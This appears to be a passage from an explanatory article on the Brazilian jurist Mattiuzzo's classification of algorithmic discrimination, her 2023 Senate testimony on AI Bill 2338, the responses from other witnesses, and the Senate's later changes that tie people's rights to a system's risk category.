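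Other Brazilian researchers start from racism rather than statistics. Tarcízio Silva, who studies race and digital technology, describes algorithmic racism as "a technologization and automation of structural racism" in The Rio Times' *Algorithms*. Structural racism here means racial inequality that ordinary institutions keep producing, whether or not anyone in them is prejudiced. The legal scholar Bianca Kremer also focuses on race in her doctoral work on algorithms, which draws on the Black feminist thinker Lélia Gonzalez.

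The examples in The Rio Times show what this approach adds. A photo service labelled a Black person as a gorilla, and a social network's automatic cropping favoured white faces. On another network, a Black woman's posts reached far more people when she posted pictures of white women. Mendes and Mattiuzzo could call the first case a statistical error, but that wouldn't explain why such errors keep affecting the same people. The last case involves no prediction about an individual from a group average, so their account of statistical discrimination barely applies to it.

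Mattiuzzo recognised the underlying problem in her dissertation, where she wrote that police who concentrate on Black neighbourhoods will find more Black offenders, and that their records will then seem to confirm their belief. The 2019 article would have covered this problem if it had kept the category of reproduction. Her approach is still useful to courts, which usually need to identify a particular fault by a particular company. It also protects people whom a theory of racism would not cover, such as the Germans who checked their credit scores.

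Later legal scholars have used the four types more than they have criticized them. Sainz, Gabardo and Ongaratto (2024), in *Discriminação Algorítmica no Brasil*, reviewed 36 Brazilian legal publications on the subject and found that the field was young and repeatedly discussed similar cases. They called the four types an innovative proposal and used them to explain algorithmic discrimination, but noted that scholars had not agreed on a classification.

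Sainz and colleagues also changed the classification in two ways. They put unrepresentative samples under statistical error, which therefore covers part of what Mattiuzzo had called reproduction. They added that leaving out sensitive information can be unfair when a just result depends on it. This corrects the third type, which treats only the use of such information as a danger.

Research centred on race has grown more slowly. Nicholas Moura da Luz set out to survey work on algorithmic racism in hiring up to May 2025, but found so little, especially in Portuguese, that he widened the subject to algorithmic discrimination. In *Entre Discriminações*, Paulo and Martins connect the two lines of research by linking algorithmic discrimination to structural discrimination.

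Another proposal, in *Artificial intelligence, Law and algorithmic fairness*, addresses the missing threshold in the second type. The paper recommends that Brazil regulate these systems with fairness criteria set for each field after public debate. A lending rule could then state what share of good borrowers a bank may wrongly refuse, and whether that share may differ between Black and white applicants. Such criteria can conflict. If two groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot give scores that mean the same thing for both groups and also have the same error rates for both.

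## Her case on Brazil's AI bill and the replies to it

When Mattiuzzo wrote her dissertation, Brazilian law dealt with discriminatory algorithms mostly through general rules on consumers, credit and personal data. By 2023 the Senate was considering a bill that addressed such algorithms directly, and she gave evidence on it for IBRAC.

### The Commission of Jurists and its draft

In 2022 the Senate asked a group of legal experts, the Commission of Jurists, to draft a single text to replace several earlier bills on AI. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, Mattiuzzo's co-author, was its rapporteur, the member in charge of the report and the draft. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338 (*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*).

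The bill sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' social behaviour to decide, unfairly or disproportionately, who gets public services. It listed 14 high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, medical applications and criminal investigation, and required impact assessments for them. Suppliers had to classify their systems before selling them, but a public authority could overrule their classification.

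Parts of the bill resemble what Mattiuzzo and Mendes had written. Mattiuzzo had complained that the LGPD forbids only discriminatory goals, and the bill defined discrimination by purpose or effect. It also let people contest conclusions drawn from unsuitable data, drawn from unreliable statistics or reached without enough attention to the individual. These grounds are close to three of the four types in the 2019 article. Mendes's role may explain the resemblance, but she was one of 18 members and these ideas were common among specialists.

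In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the bill alongside competing bills, according to the report by Senator Gomes, the committee's rapporteur.

### What Mattiuzzo told the Senate

The committee heard ten witnesses on 26 October 2023 and gave each ten minutes. Mattiuzzo went first and said she was speaking for IBRAC. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), she attributes the main positions to the institute, so they are better evidence of what IBRAC wanted than of what she would have argued on her own.

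She began by saying that Brazil needed an AI strategy as well as a law. Its existing strategy document had too little on industrial policy and technological development. She pointed out that Canada had begun its strategic discussion in 2017, the European Union had agreed a coordinated plan in 2018, South Korea had followed in 2019 and the United States had published a major report in 2021. All had started on strategy before legislation or had worked on both together.

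The government met part of this request in July 2024, when it presented an AI plan worth about 23 billion reais over four years. But AI can harm people while Brazil waits for a strategy. Fernanda Rodrigues, research coordinator at the internet research institute IRIS, told the same hearing that Brazil had to deal with the damage AI was already doing, however uncertain the technology's future was.

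Mattiuzzo then described two ways to regulate. A law could set out broad principles, such as keeping human beings at the centre, and leave the detailed rules for later. An earlier bill from 2020 took this approach, which might suit a country that had not yet settled its strategy. Or a law could give people specific rights and impose specific duties on companies, as Bill 2338 did, so that the rules would shape the technology as it developed. She did not choose between them on IBRAC's behalf, saying only that if the Senate chose specific rights, they had to fit the country's strategic aims.

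Mattiuzzo supported the bill's central idea that obligations should grow with risk, since a single law would cover many industries and very different systems, and it made little sense to treat them all alike. She objected to the bill's approach to the rights of people affected by AI, which she thought no other country had created in this form. The bill gave people the same rights whatever a system's level of risk, she said, and did not explain how to adapt them. She asked Congress to fix this.

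### Drownings and Nicolas Cage

In her view, the bill included these rights largely because of the risk of discrimination, which comes from the way AI systems find patterns. A system learns to tell Portuguese from German by seeing many examples of each. Facial recognition systems learned mostly from pictures of white Western men, so they often failed to recognise Black people or mistook one person for another.

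Engineers know to check for racial bias, but other harmful patterns may look random. Mattiuzzo used a well-known chart showing that, from 1999 to 2009, the number of people who drowned after falling into a swimming pool rose and fell much like the number of films featuring Nicolas Cage. Anyone can see that this is a coincidence, or spurious correlation, but an AI system may treat it as meaningful unless someone has trained it to separate relevant patterns from irrelevant ones.

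Coincidences like this are easy to find. Tyler Vigen, who made the chart famous, gives the correlation as about 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two unrelated series of 11 random numbers will be at least that strongly correlated, positively or negatively, about 2.5% of the time. Comparing the films with 1,000 unrelated series would therefore produce about 25 such matches on average, and machine learning systems often search through far more patterns than that.

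A hiring system might find, by chance, that past employees who applied late at night were less productive, and then reject good applicants for a reason nobody would think to look for. This example is a good argument for letting people ask why a system rejected them. It is a weaker argument for tying that right to risk, since lawmakers cannot list in advance every pattern that will turn out to be harmful. But they can list the uses in which a bad pattern would do the most damage, such as hiring, and the bill defined high risk this way.

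Mattiuzzo's description of the bill was only partly accurate, because some rights depended on a decision's effect, though not on the system's risk category. The rights to advance information and to an explanation applied to every system. But a person could normally contest a decision, or ask a human to review it, only if it had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. For decisions that were hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life, the bill required a human to make the final choice.

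Her criticism is strongest against the right to an explanation. A film recommendation service would have had 15 days, extendable once by another 15, to tell any user who asked which data it had used, where the data came from and which factors mattered most. That is a lot of work when the harm at stake is a bad film suggestion. Carlos Affonso de Souza, who spoke for the internet companies' association Abranet, similarly objected to the term "affected person" because AI would soon affect everyone several times a day.

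### Estela Aranha's defence of general rights

Estela Aranha, then the Justice Ministry's special adviser on digital rights and a former member of the Commission of Jurists, told the senators that the commission had deliberately combined regulation by risk with regulation by rights. She argued that rights are general by nature, so people have the same rights whatever a system's risk, but how much a company must do to respect them depends on its system's impact.

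She gave the example of people who work through an app. If an algorithm sets their pay and decides when they lose their work, it is in effect their employment contract, and they need to know its rules. Users of other systems might need much less transparency.

Aranha also responded to the observation that Brazil's list of rights was unusual. She said the European Union could leave such rights out of its AI Act because its data protection law already included several of them, such as human review, while Brazil had no equivalent set of protections.

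She was right about human review. The LGPD does not require a human to carry out the reviews it provides for, because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019 and Congress let the veto stand. But the European comparison also supports IBRAC's position. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, added a right to an explanation for certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Europe therefore linked this right to risk, much as IBRAC wanted Brazil to do.

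Aranha and Mattiuzzo were closer than they may have sounded, since both wanted specific protections against discrimination and thought that companies' duties should vary. They differed on whether the risk category should decide if a person has a right at all, or only how much a company must do to honour it. Mattiuzzo, however, asked the Senate to adapt rights to risk without saying whether users of low-risk systems should have fewer of them. If she only wanted clearer guidance, Aranha had little reason to disagree.

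The choice matters because suppliers classify their own systems first. If the right to an explanation depends on the category, a supplier that wrongly labels its system low-risk also denies people the explanation that might have exposed the mistake. General rights avoid this problem, but regulators and judges then have to work out what counts as a fair explanation for everything from a playlist recommendation to a job rejection, and companies won't know the answer in advance.

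### Fernanda Rodrigues on uses to ban

Rodrigues agreed that regulation should be based on risk, but she wanted Brazil to assess risk in light of its own history, including slavery. She said that principles alone could not deal with the harm AI was causing, and that the law should expressly require companies to take an anti-racist approach. She also wanted impact assessments and audits that went beyond a checklist, before and after a system reached the market.

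She thought no safeguard would be enough for some uses of AI. She asked the Senate to ban facial recognition in public spaces, especially for policing, and predictive policing, in which software estimates where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The bill would have allowed the police to use continuous remote identification in public to investigate crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, look for victims or missing people, or respond to a crime in progress. A specific federal law and a judge would both have had to authorise this use.

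Rodrigues also recommended Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), a technical note from a coalition of digital rights groups that includes IRIS. She told the committee that the note also called for bans on credit scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and emotion recognition. Banning credit scoring goes well beyond Mattiuzzo's position in her dissertation, which treated it as a legitimate business that needed better rules.

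Both women linked facial recognition to harm to Black people. Mattiuzzo described errors from the training data, which suggests that better data would help. Rodrigues instead argued that racism is built into Brazilian policing and criminal justice. On that view, even a perfectly accurate system could do harm, because the police would use it mainly on Black people. Explanations and appeals would not solve this either, since they come after the police have stopped someone. Mattiuzzo did not say whether she would ban the technology, so they disagree more about what causes the harm than about a stated policy.

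### The seat belt

Members of the public had asked the committee whether a law would hold back innovation. In her closing remarks, Mattiuzzo said it was somewhat fallacious, or at least simplistic, to treat regulation and innovation as completely incompatible. She gave the example of seat belt rules, which restrict car design and cost carmakers money but which people now accept as sensible. She said the difficulty was finding rules that did not create insurmountable problems for innovators. Rodrigues had also called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one.

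Seat belts are a convenient example because they are cheap and their benefits are easy to measure. It is much harder to estimate what a right to an explanation costs or how much discrimination it prevents. Seat belts are also compulsory in all cars, whether safe or dangerous, so the comparison fits Aranha's general rights at least as well as IBRAC's graded ones.

IBRAC, whose members include companies with a stake in the outcome, took a moderate position compared with others at the hearing. It accepted that Brazil might choose specific rights and asked for a better version of them. Adriana Rollo of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence preferred a more flexible, principles-based law. She complained that the bill treated almost everything in health care as high-risk, including a Brazilian start-up's system that reads medical reports so that women with breast cancer can begin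 treatment sooner. Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, said that the bill was based on fear and that risk lay in particular activities, not in whole sectors.

### What the Senate changed

The Senate passed a rewritten bill on 10 December 2024. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators who voted against it. The new text gives people some rights against any AI system and further rights only against high-risk ones.

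| Right | 2023 bill | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To know that one is dealing with AI | Any system | Any system, except those used only for cybersecurity or cyberdefence |
| Privacy and data protection | Any system | Any system |
| Freedom from unlawful discrimination, and correction of bias | Any system | Any system |
| Explanation of a decision | Any system, within 15 days, with one extension | High-risk systems, within a reasonable time |
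| To contest a decision | Decisions with significant effects, or based on discriminatory or unreasonable conclusions | High-risk systems |
| Human review | Decisions with significant effects | High-risk systems, depending on context, risk and the state of the technology |

Rights therefore now vary with a system's risk category, broadly as IBRAC had asked. Marina Pita, an official in the president's communications office, made the same observation in a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, *PL 2338/2023 Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*. The text also requires the regulator to issue guidelines on how people can exercise their rights, so it supplies some of the guidance Mattiuzzo had found missing.

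The Senate's record of the bill does not link these changes to her or to IBRAC. Senators submitted more than 200 amendments, the committee held many other hearings, and several industry groups wanted lighter duties. The two-tier structure also resembles the law the EU had adopted a few months earlier.

The change weakened a protection directly relevant to Mattiuzzo's own example. The 2023 bill let people contest conclusions based on "imprecise or statistically unreliable methods", which would have covered a spurious correlation. The Senate's text no longer includes this rule in its general articles on rights. Someone treated unfairly by a low-risk system still has the right not to suffer discrimination, but the bill gives them no right to the explanation they might need to prove discrimination. The LGPD would still let them ask for a review if the decision was fully automated and used their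 personal data.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the coalition to which IRIS belongs, proposed a remedy in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025). It accepted that rights should vary with risk, which brings it closer to IBRAC than the 2023 hearing might suggest. But it wanted the rights to explanation, contestation and human review to apply to any system that demonstrably causes harm or danger, whatever its risk category. This would help people who can already show what went wrong more than those who need an explanation to find out.

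Coalizão Direitos na Rede also objected that the Senate's text waives human supervision of a high-risk system if supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that the company adopts effective alternatives. The coalition wanted to keep such systems off the market. In *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), Data Privacy Brasil proposed a right to object to the use of personal data to train AI systems of any risk level. The organisation argued that the LGPD's existing right to object had done little to stop X, LinkedIn and Meta from training AI on their users' data.

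The Senate classed facial recognition in policing as an excessive risk but kept several exceptions, so Rodrigues did not get the ban she wanted. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) was still asking for a ban without exceptions. The coalition nevertheless wanted the bill to pass. Paula Guedes, a member of its AI working group, told Brasil de Fato (2024) that the text guaranteed a minimum of safety, although the Chamber would need to discuss further changes.

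### Her later role and the bill's progress

It is unclear whether Mattiuzzo thinks the Senate solved the problem she raised. Since 2023, her documented part in the debate has been as a director of IBRAC, which does not show her own view of the bill. Her fullest statements in her own name about regulating algorithms date from 2019, before both versions of the bill.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, where a special committee took it up. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. The deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first. Any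 changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate, which can reject them.

By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to follow the electoral court's stricter rules on AI in that year's campaigns, but Brazil still had no general AI law. It is unclear whether the Chamber voted between the elections and early December 2026, or whether Ribeiro's revision will keep the division of rights into two groups.
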